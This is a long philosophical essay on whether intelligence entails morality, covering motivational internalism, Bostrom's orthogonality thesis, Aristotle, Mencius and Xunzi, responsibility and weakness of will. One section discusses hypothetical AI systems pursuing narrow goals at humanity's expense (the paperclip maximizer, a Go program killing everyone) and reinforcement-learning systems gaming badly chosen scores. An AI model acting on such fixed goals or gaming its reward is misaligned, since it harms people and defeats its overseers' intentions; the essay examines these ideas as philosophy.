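### Whether a moral judgment must move the person who makes it

Motivational internalists hold that a sincere moral judgment necessarily moves the person who makes it, while externalists think it moves only people who also care about morality. The usual test case is the amoralist, whom Leonard Dung describes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). An example would be a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives her friends excellent moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it herself. Psychopaths may be real examples. Externalists say that she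 makes moral judgments but doesn't care about them. Internalists usually admit that such a professor could exist, but say that she isn't really making moral judgments and may not fully grasp the concept of wrongness.

In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 41 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45 per cent favoured externalism. Many internalists hold a weaker view, on which a moral judgment motivates a person only if she is psychologically normal or practically rational. This view is compatible with the case of Stocker's exhausted politician, who still believes he could do good but no longer wants to.

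The best evidence for internalism is that people's motives usually change along with their moral judgments. If an argument convinces a woman that eating meat is wrong, she will normally feel some reluctance about her next steak, even if she eats it. Externalists say this is because she has a general wish to do what is right. Michael Smith objected in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that this makes good people's concern for others oddly indirect, as if a father helped his children because it is right and not because he loves them. But a father can have both motives, and he may need the general one when love doesn't motivate him. I find externalism easier to believe, mainly because the professor seems to understand everything her colleagues understand.

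The professor is a problem for the claim that intelligence is inherently moral, whether externalists or strong internalists are right. If externalists are right, she makes moral judgments that don't move her, so the motivation claim is false. If strong internalists are right, the motivation claim is true by definition, but she makes no moral judgments despite being as intelligent as anybody, so the judgment claim is false. Anyone who wants to keep both claims has to show that she is impossible. Internalism doesn't establish this, because it is a view about what to call her state of mind.

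Most people who think intelligence can serve any aim reject the motivation claim. Hume can more easily reject the other claim, because he says moral judgments are feelings of approval and disapproval. A being with a superb intellect but no such feelings would therefore make no moral judgments.

### Any intelligence with any goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the view its modern general form in 2012 with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike money, which most people want for what it buys. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine far more intelligent than any human, whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, and which turns everything into paperclips, including people. The "almost" allows for awkward combinations,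 such as a very intelligent agent whose final goal is to be stupid.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill in finding means to ends, which Aristotle called cleverness. His thesis resembles a point Hume made against philosophers who believed that right and wrong bind every rational mind. Hume wrote that it is "one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it", and that his opponents had to prove a necessary connection between the two. He thought that people learn what moves a mind only from experience, and so can't prove in advance what would move every possible mind. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume's theory of motivation, because even if a moral belief provides some motivation by itself, a strong enough desire for paperclips could outweigh it.

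Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that this notion of intelligence is too narrow. They accept that skill in finding means can serve any goal. But the machines that worry Bostrom are supposed to have the kind of intelligence people have, only more of it, and people can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing. Someone brought up to devote his life to counting grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up.

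Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep reconsidering what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may realize that crushing the child is not the point. Müller and Cannon then imagine a superhuman Go program that can work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning. They ask why it could not also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go, and say it seems arbitrary to stop its thinking short of that.

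Müller and Cannon's examples support their case less than they seem to. The general gives up the battle because she wants to win the war, and the adult lets the child win because he wants them both to enjoy the afternoon. Each revises a smaller goal to serve a larger one, which Hume could easily explain. To refute the orthogonality thesis, Müller and Cannon need to show that reasoning can overturn a goal that serves no further goal, and that every sufficiently intelligent agent would reason this way. Examples of people revising their goals don't show this.

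Dung defends the thesis while conceding most of what its critics say. A superintelligent machine might be better than anyone at working out what it morally ought to do, and it might be perfectly able to reconsider its goals. But if all it wants is paperclips, it has no reason to stop wanting them, because then there would be fewer paperclips. It would change its goal only in unusual circumstances where doing so led to more paperclips. In a short summary of his article, Dung gives the example of a football player who wants his team to win. The player has reason not to stop wanting this, because he might then join the other side.

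Dung also answers an argument of Olle Häggström's. If there are moral truths, if a superintelligence would know them, and if internalism is true, then it seems the machine would want to do what is right. Dung replies that internalism doesn't make anything happen inside the machine. If it says that killing is wrong while turning people into paperclips, internalists will conclude that it isn't making a genuine moral judgment, which Dung says is not comforting.

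Dung's positive evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system to earn as high a score as possible. They can choose almost any score, and systems become very good at earning even badly chosen ones. Some have learned to go round in circles in a video game because this earned more points than playing properly. A system can therefore be skilled at a game without having a sensible aim in it. Dung accepts that it is an open question whether developers could choose the score as freely and still produce a system that can handle all sorts of real problems. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that a mind may learn to respond to evidence and to moral considerations in closely connected ways, so that removing the second ability would be hard to do without damaging the first. If he is right, highly intelligent beings without any moral sensitivity would still be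 possible, but there might be few of them.

### People have more than one aim

The argument that an agent has no reason to change its goals depends on the agent having a single, fixed final goal. Hardly any human being is like that. The ambitious magistrate wants her promotion, but she may also want to be fair, to be able to tell her daughter about her work, and to sleep well. If she thinks about the unjust order, she can find reasons against it among the things she already cares about, and so criticize one of her goals by appealing to others.

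Dung suggests that people's final goals might be basic drives, like those for food and air, which nobody revises. The example of a hunger striker gives this some support, since she refuses food but is still hungry. But if final goals are only such drives, they do not include loyalty, ambition or the love of justice, and the thesis does not cover most of what people argue about in ethics. His other suggestion, that intelligence and final goals might be independent in machines but not in human beings, is more plausible.

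*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a passage in which Bostrom also distinguishes people from machines. He thinks an intelligent social species might resent free-riders, be loyal to its own group and care about its reputation, while an artificial mind need not care about any of these things. The essay criticizes people for concluding that bad goals are likely because they are theoretically possible. The same inference would be a mistake about human beings, since a person with a great intellect and no concern for anyone may be possible without being common.

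Hume thought everyone has some benevolence. It might be too weak to move "even a hand or finger", but it will still make a person prefer what helps people to what harms them when nothing else is at stake. If he is right, something close to the motivation claim is true of human beings, but because of their feelings rather than their intelligence.

Having many aims doesn't guarantee that reflection will improve them. The magistrate may notice that her scruples are hindering her career and decide that they are childish. She would be using the same ability to reconsider her goals, perhaps very intelligently. People's aims also change when they have children, fall ill or make new friends, often without much reasoning.

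### Singer's escalator

The philosopher Peter Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, gives the best reply in defence of reason, partly because he accepts much of the evolutionary story, including that human beings inherited a readiness to help their relatives and return favours. But he thinks that reasoning can lead people to conclusions they never meant to reach, and compares it to an escalator whose top is out of sight. People who began by counting things eventually arrived at prime numbers and square roots, because these follow from the idea of number. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes once came across a theorem in Euclid and swore that it was impossible. He followed the proof back from one theorem to another until he had to accept it.

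Singer thinks ethics has a similar logic. Imagine that a woman in an early human tribe says she may take the nuts other people have gathered, but nobody may take hers. The others will ask what the difference is. "It benefits me" won't satisfy them, since each of them could say the same. She has to give a reason that the whole group could accept. A warrior might say that his skill in fighting entitles him to a larger share, but then he must accept that equally good fighters should get the same share, and that he should get less when his skill fades.

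The warrior's reason may only disguise self-interest, but in Singer's view it still gives other people something to argue with. If the warrior's brother never fights and still takes a double share, a gatherer can ask why. Once people are used to such arguments, they can ask why warriors should count for more at all, and later why the tribe's own members should count for more than strangers. Singer believes that consistency eventually leads people to give equal weight to everyone's interests.

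A Humean can accept much of this. Singer quotes Hume's remark that someone making a moral claim has to choose "a point of view, common to him with others". Hume also thought that people correct their partial feelings by reflecting on general rules. Reasoning can show the warrior that his principle doesn't cover his brother. Reasoning also gives him a motive to put this right if he wants the gatherers to keep sharing their nuts with him, because he needs their agreement.

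But that motive came from wanting the nuts, and it ends when he no longer needs anyone's agreement. He doesn't need the next tribe's agreement if his own tribe can defeat them. The officials at Wannsee had to justify themselves to one another and to their superiors, but not to the people whose murder they were organizing. Consistency wouldn't necessarily have stopped them either. Someone who notices that he cares about the suffering of his own people but not of others can remove the inconsistency by caring about everyone. He can also remove it by deciding that he only ever cared about his own people, not about suffering as such.

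The comparison with mathematics has the same weakness. Euclid's proof succeeded once it changed what Hobbes believed. Singer's argument might convince a man that, from an impartial point of view, his interests matter no more than a stranger's, but he still has to want to act from that point of view. Many people dislike being inconsistent, which may help, but not everyone has that feeling, and it competes with other desires. In the preface to the 2011 edition, Singer wrote that he had become more open to the idea of objective reasons for action. If such reasons exist, a man who accepts the argument and ignores it is making a mistake, but he may still ignore it.

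Singer's argument works best where people have to justify their actions to each other, and there it can restrain even insincere people. The sensible knave takes the envelope only because he is sure that nobody will ever ask him about it. Most people in his position would be too ashamed to take it, and few of them learned that shame from an argument.

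## The view that a moral capacity can be used well or badly

Aristotle thought people are born able to become good, and that whether they do depends largely on their habits. A fair magistrate and a corrupt one may therefore be equally able to tell right from wrong. Part of this view answers a puzzle in Plato's *Hippias Minor* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1926), where Socrates argues that a person who does wrong on purpose is better than one who does it by mistake.

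### If justice were a skill

In Plato's Lesser Hippias, the sophist Hippias says that Homer made Achilles truthful and Odysseus a liar, and that the two are opposites. Socrates asks him what it takes to lie about arithmetic. Someone who can multiply three by seven hundred can give a wrong answer every time, while someone who can't may try to lie and say 2,100 by accident. The expert is therefore the most reliable liar about numbers and also the best at telling the truth about them.

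Socrates then compares people who fail on purpose with people who can't help it, and Hippias agrees with him in each case. A runner who goes slowly on purpose is better than one who can't go any faster. The same is true of a wrestler who lets himself fall, a singer who chooses to sing out of tune and an archer who means to miss. A doctor who deliberately harms a patient's body knows more medicine than one who does it out of ignorance.

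Socrates says that justice must be a power of the soul, a kind of knowledge, or both. In each case, the more capable soul is more just, and when it does wrong, it does so on purpose, as a good runner does when he runs badly. So the person who does wrong on purpose, "if there be such a man", is the good man. Hippias says he can't agree with this conclusion, and Socrates says he can't either, though the argument is his own.

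Hippias had already pointed out that the law punishes deliberate wrongs more severely than accidental ones, and most people would agree with the law. A magistrate who jails an innocent man because she misread a date has done something bad, but one who jails him to protect her promotion has done something worse. If justice were a skill like archery, the second magistrate would be the more just of the two, because she knows more about fair hearings and would run them very well if she wanted to.

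The qualification "if there be such a man" lets Socrates avoid the difficulty. He argues in other dialogues that nobody does wrong willingly, and if that is true, there is no such man and the conclusion is harmless. People who believe that the ambitious magistrate could exist need a different answer.

### Aristotle's answer

Aristotle, in the *Metaphysics*, calls Socrates's argument misleading. Socrates had said that feet that limp on purpose are better than feet that can't help limping. Aristotle replies that a man who limps on purpose is only imitating a limp. If he deliberately made himself lame, he would presumably be worse than someone lame by accident, and Aristotle thinks the same is true of character. A fast runner who jogs so that his friend can win is still fast, but a magistrate who knowingly signs an unjust order to jail a man isn't imitating injustice, because the man is actually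 jailed.

Aristotle also thinks the dialogue is wrong about liars. He says a false person is fond of falsehoods for their own sake and good at getting others to believe them. This is too narrow, since most liars want money or want to stay out of trouble. But he is right that being able to lie doesn't make someone a liar, just as knowing how to falsify accounts doesn't make an accountant a fraud.

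Aristotle's theory of abilities explains why some abilities can be used well or badly. Fire can only heat things, but medicine can produce either health or disease, because a doctor who understands health also understands its absence. If she knows how much of a drug will cure a patient, she probably knows how much would kill him. Aristotle adds that medical knowledge is about health first, and about disease only as the absence of health. This brings him a little closer to Kant, who called the possibility of doing wrong an inability, but Aristotle still thinks a doctor who poisons a patient is using her medical knowledge.

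A capacity that can be used well or badly can't operate by itself. Fire burns dry straw whenever the two touch. But medical knowledge enables a doctor both to heal and to harm, so if it worked automatically, she would have to do both to her patient at the same time. Aristotle concludes that something else, desire or will, must determine which she does. If she decisively wants to heal a patient who is in front of her, and nothing prevents her, she does. Her medical knowledge explains how she healed him, but not why she healed him instead of poisoning him.

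In the second book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks whether virtues are passions, such as anger; faculties, such as the ability to feel anger; or states of character, which make people respond well or badly. Someone who becomes furious over a slightly late train is in a bad state with regard to anger. Nobody praises or blames him for being able to get angry, since everyone has that ability by nature. Aristotle concludes that virtues are states of character.

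In the fifth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle adds that a state, unlike a skill, doesn't produce opposite results. Health makes people walk in a healthy way and never makes them hobble. Justice likewise makes people act justly and want what is just. A healthy man can still hobble on purpose, and a just magistrate may sign an unjust order. Aristotle can say that she signed it out of fear or ambition, not out of justice. He needs this explanation because otherwise a single lapse would prove that she had never been just.

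Socrates therefore went wrong in assuming that justice must be a power or a kind of knowledge. Aristotle says in the sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that in a skill "he who errs willingly is preferable", but that with the virtues the reverse is true. We need to consider what someone wants to hit when we judge whether he is a good man, but not when we judge whether he is a good archer.

People relied on the distinction between having a moral capacity and being good before Aristotle had a name for it, so it doesn't depend on his including good aims in the meaning of "virtue". Parents choosing a babysitter, for example, want to know both whether she can calm a crying baby and whether she will bother to do it.

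### Cleverness, natural virtue and practical wisdom

Aristotle uses "cleverness" to mean the ability to achieve whatever goal one has chosen. It deserves praise if the goal is noble, and otherwise it is "mere smartness". A clever bad man may even deliberate correctly, in the sense that he gets what he set out to get, though it is a great evil. The ambitious magistrate shows cleverness in how she words her unjust order.

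Some people are brave or fair-minded from birth. Aristotle calls this "natural virtue" and thinks it can do harm in a person who lacks understanding, just as a strong man who can't see will fall heavily. A naturally generous boy may mean well but leave his family unable to pay the rent by giving the money to a stranger with a sad story.

Practical wisdom combines good aims with the ability to see how to act on them, and it depends on experience of particular cases. Aristotle observes that young people can be excellent mathematicians but not practically wise, because mathematics deals with abstractions, while practical wisdom requires experience they haven't had time to gain. He also says that someone who knows that light meat is wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for people's health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. If he is right, a person could be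 very good at the abstract reasoning that intelligence tests measure and still have poor moral judgment. This weakens the accuracy claim but doesn't refute it, since intelligent people might also learn faster from experience.

Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom, which issues commands, from understanding, which "only judges". Understanding is the ability to judge soundly what other people say about practical matters. The ethics professor who ignores her own excellent advice has understanding in this sense, but she isn't practically wise.

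Aristotle says that "it is impossible to be practically wise without being good", because wickedness deceives people about what is worth aiming at. He also says that nobody can be fully good without practical wisdom. Since each requires the other, he thinks people develop both together through training. For example, a girl may at first share her sweets because her father insists. Later she comes to like being fair, and by then she has also learned that her brother cares about the red ones and that giving a diabetic cousin an equal share isn't kind. Children who have nobody to teach them this way start at a disadvantage they didn't choose.

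Aristotle also thinks that anyone with practical wisdom has all the virtues. This is harder to believe, because most people know somebody who is brave but unfair. Aristotle accepts that natural virtues can occur separately, but he would say that an unfair person's courage isn't yet the full virtue, because that person doesn't reliably see what is worth being brave for. By this standard very few people are good, though someone who falls short of it may still be decent.

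### Mencius and Xunzi on who can become good

Chinese philosophers had a similar debate in the fourth and third centuries BCE. Mencius, a follower of Confucius, said that human nature is good. Xunzi, a later Confucian, replied that it is bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi*, both believed that everyone has the capacity to become good, but they meant different things by "nature" (*xing*). Mencius used the word for the condition a living thing reaches if all goes well, or for its tendency to get there. Xunzi used it for what people have at birth.

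Mencius asks us to imagine someone who suddenly sees a child about to fall into a well. He says anyone would feel alarm and compassion, and not because they wanted to please the child's parents, gain a good reputation or avoid hearing the child scream. A blog post that quotes the passage, *the dark side of human nature* (2012), expresses doubt that everyone reacts this way. Even if everyone does, a person can feel alarmed and still not help.

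Mencius calls compassion one of four "sprouts" of virtue, along with a sense of shame, courtesy, and approval and disapproval. In the translation quoted by Philosophy Break, he says that people have these sprouts just as they have four limbs. He says that people who develop the sprouts can care for everyone "within the Four Seas", while those who don't can't even look after their parents.

In *Xunzi and Mencius Meld*, a blog exchange, scholars of Chinese philosophy discuss another remark by Mencius, who explains that by calling people good he means they are capable of becoming good. He says some people turn out many times better than others because the others don't make the most of their natural gifts. His claim that human nature is good is therefore consistent with the existence of tyrants.

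One of Mencius's examples is King Xuan of Qi, who spared an ox because he couldn't bear to see it frightened on its way to be sacrificed, but did little for his subjects. Mencius tells him that a man who says he can't jump over the sea with a mountain under his arm is telling the truth, but a man who says he can't break off a twig for an old person just doesn't want to. Mencius thinks the king is like the second man. Sparing the ox shows that the king can feel compassion, so he has no excuse for feeling none for his people.

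In *The Nature of Man is Evil* (trans. Homer H. Dubs, 1928), Xunzi compares people to crooked wood, which a carpenter has to steam and bend to make straight. He argues that people are born wanting profit and envying one another, and will fight if they follow these desires. Goodness comes from *wei*, deliberate effort or artifice. A hungry man who lets his elders eat first acts against his nature because he has learned the rules of proper conduct. The word translated as "evil" is closer to "detestable", and some scholars doubt that Xunzi wrote this chapter.

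This example shows only that good manners conflict with one natural desire. The man is hungry by nature, but he may also be fond of his elders by nature. If so, his upbringing has strengthened one natural feeling against another, which is much closer to what Mencius thought.

Xunzi nevertheless accepts the saying that anyone in the street could become a Yu, a legendary sage-king. Ordinary people can understand what a father owes his son and what a subject owes a ruler, so they have the faculties to learn and practice benevolence. But Xunzi separates two words that English usually translates as "can". *Keyi* means that something is possible for a person, and *neng* means that he is actually able to do it. It is possible to walk across the whole world on foot, he says, yet nobody has ever been able to. Carpenters and farmers could do each other's work, but they aren't able to. In the same way,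 it is possible for anyone to become a sage, but most people aren't able to.

One of the scholars in the blog exchange compares a similar distinction in Mencius, between *keyi* and *neng*, to Aristotle's two kinds of potential. A baby can speak Greek in the sense that it can learn to, while a Greek woman already knows how to, even when she is asleep. *Keyi* is like the baby's potential and *neng* is like the woman's.

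When people say that a wrongdoer could have behaved better, they may mean that he could have done so at the time, or that he could have become a different sort of man through twenty years of training. Xunzi's argument about the man in the street shows only the second, which gives us little reason to blame someone for what he did at the time.

Mencius and Xunzi also disagree about how much help people need. The scholar who began the exchange argues that Mencius thought the sprouts would grow by themselves if nobody damaged them. Mencius made fun of a farmer who pulled at his seedlings to make them taller. Xunzi thought that people need teachers and rituals to shape them, which raises the question of who taught the first sages. He says that the sages marked out the right way to live with rituals, as people mark the dangerous places in a river. This may explain how they knew what the rituals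 should be, but it doesn't explain why people born selfish would want to guide others.

Tai, in *Xunzi on Human Nature and Human Mind*, emphasizes a passage from a different chapter, where Xunzi says that order and disorder depend on what the mind approves and not on what people desire. People want to live more than they want anything else, but someone may decide that it is right to die. Xunzi says that the mind can stop a person from acting on a very strong desire, and can make him act when the desire is weak. Tai concludes that human nature isn't bad in itself, and that people become bad when they choose to treat their natural desires as good reasons for acting. If Tai is right, a greedy man can't say that his nature made him steal.

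### Ability, opportunity and use

In *Can and Can't* (1964), the philosopher A. M. Honoré drew a distinction, like Xunzi's, between being able to do a kind of thing in general and being able to do it on a particular occasion. A pianist locked in a room without a piano has only the general ability. Given this distinction, there are four things to check in the magistrate's case before deciding what her unjust order shows about her.

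A magistrate needs the general ability to weigh evidence fairly. She also needs the opportunity, which she lacks if the police have hidden the alibi or someone is threatening her children. She then has to use the ability, which means opening the file. To be a good magistrate, she must do this habitually, even for the fortieth case of the day. Lacking the ability or opportunity usually excuses her, but she has no such excuse if she has both and leaves the file closed. If she has ignored files for ten years, she will find it hard to start reading them, but she still can.

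Observers easily confuse having a moral ability with using it regularly. One careful judgment proves that a person has the ability, but not that she uses it regularly. She may also have the ability and still make a careless judgment.

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give an influential account of how much ability a person needs to be responsible. They ask whether the process behind her decision was her own and whether it was responsive to reasons. Responsiveness consists of receptivity, which is recognizing a reason to act differently, and reactivity, which is acting on that reason.

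Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for receptivity than for reactivity. The reasons a person recognizes must form a pattern that others can understand, and some of them must be moral. If she thinks a £100 fine would be a good reason not to park somewhere but a £200 fine would not, she doesn't really understand fines. Reactivity requires only that the same process would have led her to act differently in at least one possible situation where she had good reason to. They think a process that can react to one such reason can react to any. Suppose the ambitious magistrate would have refused to sign if a senior judge had been watching. Then her way of deciding could react to reasons, and she is responsible for not reacting to the injustice.

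Alfred Mele objected to Fischer and Ravizza's account in 2000 with the case of a man so afraid of going outdoors that he misses his daughter's wedding, though he would leave the house if it were on fire. He understands why he should go to the wedding and would go out in a fire, so on their account he seems to count as responsible for staying at home, which is a harsh verdict on someone with a severe phobia. Fischer and Ravizza could answer that a fire would set off a different process in him, but they would then need a way to tell one process from another.

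Michael Smith's *Rational Capacities* (2003) suggests a better test. Suppose a woman can't answer an objection in a discussion and thinks of the answer on the bus home. To find out whether she could have thought of it at the time, Smith considers a range of similar situations, keeping the relevant facts about her brain fixed. Someone might have worded the objection differently, raised a closely related one, or asked her a minute later. She had the capacity and didn't use it if she would have answered well in most of these cases, but lacked it if she would have been stuck in nearly all of them.

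Smith applies the same test to whether people can make their desires fit their judgments. The man with the phobia would fail it, because he would stay indoors in nearly every similar situation, even though he would run from a fire. The magistrate would pass if she would have acted on her wish to be fair on most other days, with other defendants and slightly smaller promotions. The test doesn't specify exactly how similar the situations have to be. She may sign every time if we vary only the defendant's name, but usually refuse if we also vary what she stands to gain. This suggests that the capacity comes in degrees, which is awkward for a court that has to find her responsible or not.

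### Responsibility, equal standing and praise

Having a moral capacity makes a person responsible. Xunzi relied on this idea when he discussed people who constantly get into violent fights. He considered whether they might be mad or ill, and decided they couldn't be, because the sage-kings had punished them with death. Tai takes this to imply that it would have been wrong to punish them if they had been ill. The principle is good, but Xunzi applies it backwards. A court should first find out whether a man could control himself and only then decide whether to punish him.

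John Rawls argued in section 77 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a moral capacity also gives people equal standing. He asked what entitles human beings to equal justice, given that they differ in strength, intelligence and virtue. He answered that they are "moral persons", able to have a conception of what is good for them and a sense of justice, which is a normally effective desire to act on fair principles. In his view, a baby counts because it has the potential to develop these capacities.

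Some people have a much finer sense of justice than others, but Rawls argues that this doesn't entitle them to greater rights than anyone else who has the capacity to the minimum degree. He compares people who meet that minimum to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are nearer the centre.

Richard Arneson and others have objected that Rawls's view doesn't explain why having the minimum moral capacity matters so much when differences above it don't matter at all. Rawls could reply that people just above the minimum can already understand and keep to fair terms, which is all that others need from them. This answer is reasonable for people who cooperate with one another, but less helpful for those with severe mental disabilities, who may never reach the minimum. Rawls says that having the capacity is enough for equal justice and leaves open whether it is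 necessary.

This kind of equality does not depend on being good. Adolf Eichmann, who prepared the minutes of the Wannsee Conference, had a defence lawyer at his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, and he was entitled to one because he was a person, however monstrous his record.

Praise depends on what people do with their moral capacity. Being able to tell that bribery is wrong does not in itself deserve praise. An official who has taken bribes for years deserves some praise if he turns one down because he thinks it is wrong, but he should not yet be trusted with money. Aristotle likewise says that people who do just acts unwillingly, or out of ignorance, are not necessarily just.

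### Whether full moral understanding can be misused

John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) challenges the idea that a person could see clearly what morality requires and use that insight for evil. McDowell thinks no set of rules can specify what kindness requires in every situation, so a kind person has to see it each time. Because she reliably sees it correctly, he calls her sensitivity to what kindness requires a form of knowledge. He says that seeing the situation in this way is enough to explain why she acts, without a separate desire to be kind. Anyone who saw the situation exactly as she does would therefore act as she does.

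Suppose a woman is about to leave for a party when a friend rings in tears, and she stays on the phone. In McDowell's view, if she is fully kind, her friend's distress "silences" the party. For now the party gives her no reason to leave, so she has nothing to weigh against the distress. Someone who longs to go but makes herself stay doesn't see the situation in quite the same way. Someone who makes an excuse and hangs up sees it even less clearly, because her wish to go has clouded her view.

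If McDowell is right, moral understanding at its best can only be used well, and Socrates was closer to the truth than Aristotle's reply to the *Hippias Minor* suggests. Aristotle himself says that only a good person can see what is best. Xunzi has a similar view of the sage. In a passage Tai quotes, Xunzi says that once the mind knows the Way, it will approve of it and then keep to it.

A skilled bully seems to be a counterexample to McDowell's view. He can tell which remark about a classmate's stammer will hurt most, and he makes it, while a kind boy who can also tell keeps quiet. McDowell can reply that the bully sees that the remark will hurt but doesn't see this as a reason to keep quiet, so he misses something the kind boy sees.

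This reply saves McDowell's claim but limits it. The bully isn't wrong about the classmate's feelings, and he could probably predict what their teacher would say about the remark. He lacks concern, which McDowell has made part of seeing the situation fully. Full understanding in this sense already includes much of being good, so it can't be misused. The ability to notice and foresee suffering, and to recognize what other people call cruel, can still be used well or badly, and this is the ability that intelligence most obviously improves.

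Silencing also sets a very high standard. A woman who gives up a job abroad to look after her dying father may be right to do so and still feel that she has lost something valuable. Noticing the loss doesn't seem to make her a worse daughter. McDowell can allow her some regret, but not the thought that the job still gave her a reason to go, even though that thought seems reasonable.

The exhausted politician, who still believes he could do good but no longer wants to, is another difficulty for McDowell, who has to say that the politician no longer sees other people's suffering as he once did. That may be true, since someone who has read about suffering people for thirty years can come to see them as statistics. But he may still describe their troubles as vividly as ever. If his failure to act is the only evidence that his view has become clouded, McDowell has no independent support for that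 claim.

McDowell also needs to explain why it is fair to blame the bully, who on this account doesn't see that he has a reason to keep quiet. The natural explanation is that the bully can see it, since he does so immediately when somebody says the same thing to his little sister.

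## Why people who know what is right do wrong

People who can see that something is cruel often do it anyway, as the bully does. In the 1980s the American psychologist James Rest proposed that acting well requires four things. A person has to notice that the situation raises a moral question, judge what would be right, put doing it ahead of the other things she wants, and carry it out. Rest thought that someone could be good at one of these and bad at another, so a person can judge correctly and still act badly.

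### Four ways for a magistrate to fail

The magistrate who signs the prosecutor's form unread fails at the first part, because she does not notice that there is anything to decide. If she reads the file but takes the man's poverty as a sign that he will run, she fails at the second. The ambitious magistrate judges correctly but fails at the third, because she puts her promotion first. Another magistrate may sincerely decide to release the man, but it is six o'clock on a Friday, a release needs written reasons and the prosecutor is already annoyed, so she leaves the paperwork until Monday. She noticed, judged and chose as she should have, but she did not carry out her decision in time, so the man spends the weekend in a cell.

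Rest did not think these parts always come in this order. A magistrate who has put her career first may gradually stop opening files likely to cause trouble, and can then truthfully say she noticed nothing wrong.

Rest also designed a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test, which asks people which considerations matter most in a moral dilemma. It measures only the second part. Someone could score very high and still fail at the other three, so the test is unlikely to predict conduct very well.

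### Having knowledge and using it

Weakness of will means acting against one's own judgment of what is best to do. The ambitious magistrate isn't necessarily weak-willed, since she may have decided that signing is unjust but still best for her, all things considered. The magistrate who goes home on Friday is a better example of weakness of will, because she leaves even though she thinks staying to write the release is best in every way that matters to her.

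Socrates denied that anyone could know what is right and still do wrong. Aristotle tries to explain how people do this in the seventh book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He begins by noting that a person can have knowledge without using it, as someone who knows Greek still knows it while asleep. Practical knowledge also has a general part and a particular part. A man on a diet knows that he should avoid sweet things, and he can taste that this cake is sweet. If he puts the two together, he leaves the cake alone. But he also thinks that sweet things are pleasant, and his appetite leads him to act on that thought instead. He still knows that he should avoid sweet things, but for the moment he isn't applying that knowledge to this cake.

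Aristotle argues that saying "I really shouldn't" while eating does little to prove that a man knows he shouldn't. A drunk can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles, and students can repeat a lesson before they understand it. Aristotle compares people in the grip of a strong desire to people who are asleep, mad or drunk. His view is closer to Socrates's than it first seemed, because he agrees that passion doesn't overpower knowledge in the fullest sense.

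Aristotle's explanation works well for anger and drink, but less well for calmer failures. J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher, imagined a college dinner at which there is exactly one portion of ice cream per person. He is tempted to take two and does, without snatching or gobbling. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse", he wrote in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956). The magistrate may be just as calm as she puts on her coat on Friday evening. She can picture the man in his cell and knows what she ought to do, so it's hard to find any knowledge that she isn't using. Aristotle recognizes both people who deliberate and then don't stick to their conclusion and people whose passion stops them deliberating, but his explanation fits the second kind much better.

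Aristotle's comparison of a weak-willed person with a wicked one is still useful. The weak-willed person is like a city that has good laws but doesn't apply them, while the wicked person is like a city that applies bad laws. The weak-willed person is usually sorry afterwards, which Aristotle thinks makes her easier to cure.

### When the judgment gives way

People often avoid regret by changing what they think instead of what they do. The ambitious magistrate may not want to see herself as someone who jails people unjustly, so she rereads the file, dwells on a neighbour's vague statement, decides that the man's employer sounded evasive, and comes to believe that the evidence is good enough. She signs the same order with a clear conscience. This is self-deception, in which a person's desires distort her judgment. It is in some ways worse than weakness of will, because she no longer has the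 correct judgment to return to later.

Albert Bandura, a Canadian-American psychologist, described a related process he called "moral disengagement". He thought most people hold moral standards and feel guilty when they break them, but have ways of stopping the guilt. Luo and Bussey, in *Moral disengagement in youth*, write that it lets people act against their own standards without remorse. Bandura listed eight methods. People can say that the act serves a good cause, give it a harmless name, or compare it with something worse. They can say that they were following orders, or that everybody was involved. They can ignore the harm, blame the victims, or think of the victims as less than human.

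The officials at Wannsee used several of these. Eichmann's minutes refer to the "evacuation" of Jews to the East, and so many ministries shared the work that each official could think of his part as administration. The magistrate uses milder versions. She calls the detention a precaution, and tells herself that the prosecutor asked for it and that a higher court can always correct her.

Some excuses of this kind are true. A junior clerk who types an order, for example, is less responsible than the magistrate who signs it. Psychologists usually measure moral disengagement by asking people how much they agree with such excuses, and those who agree more tend to behave worse. This correlation doesn't show that the excuses came first, because people may also adopt them to justify what they have already done.

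### The coin in the wrapper

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues designed an experiment to test whether people want to be fair or only to appear fair. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) describes the procedure. The experimenters asked each participant to divide two tasks between themselves and a stranger. One task was easy and could earn a raffle ticket for a chance to win $30, while the other was dull and earned nothing. The participant decided alone, and the stranger would never learn that anyone had chosen.

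In the first study in *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), 16 of 20 people gave themselves the good task, and only one person said afterwards that this was moral. In the second, the experimenters suggested that flipping a coin would be fair and supplied one. Ten of the 20 participants flipped it, and nine of those ten got the good task. With a fair coin, nine or more of the ten would win only about 1% of the time, so some of them almost certainly ignored the result. Nine of the ten who didn't flip also took the good task.

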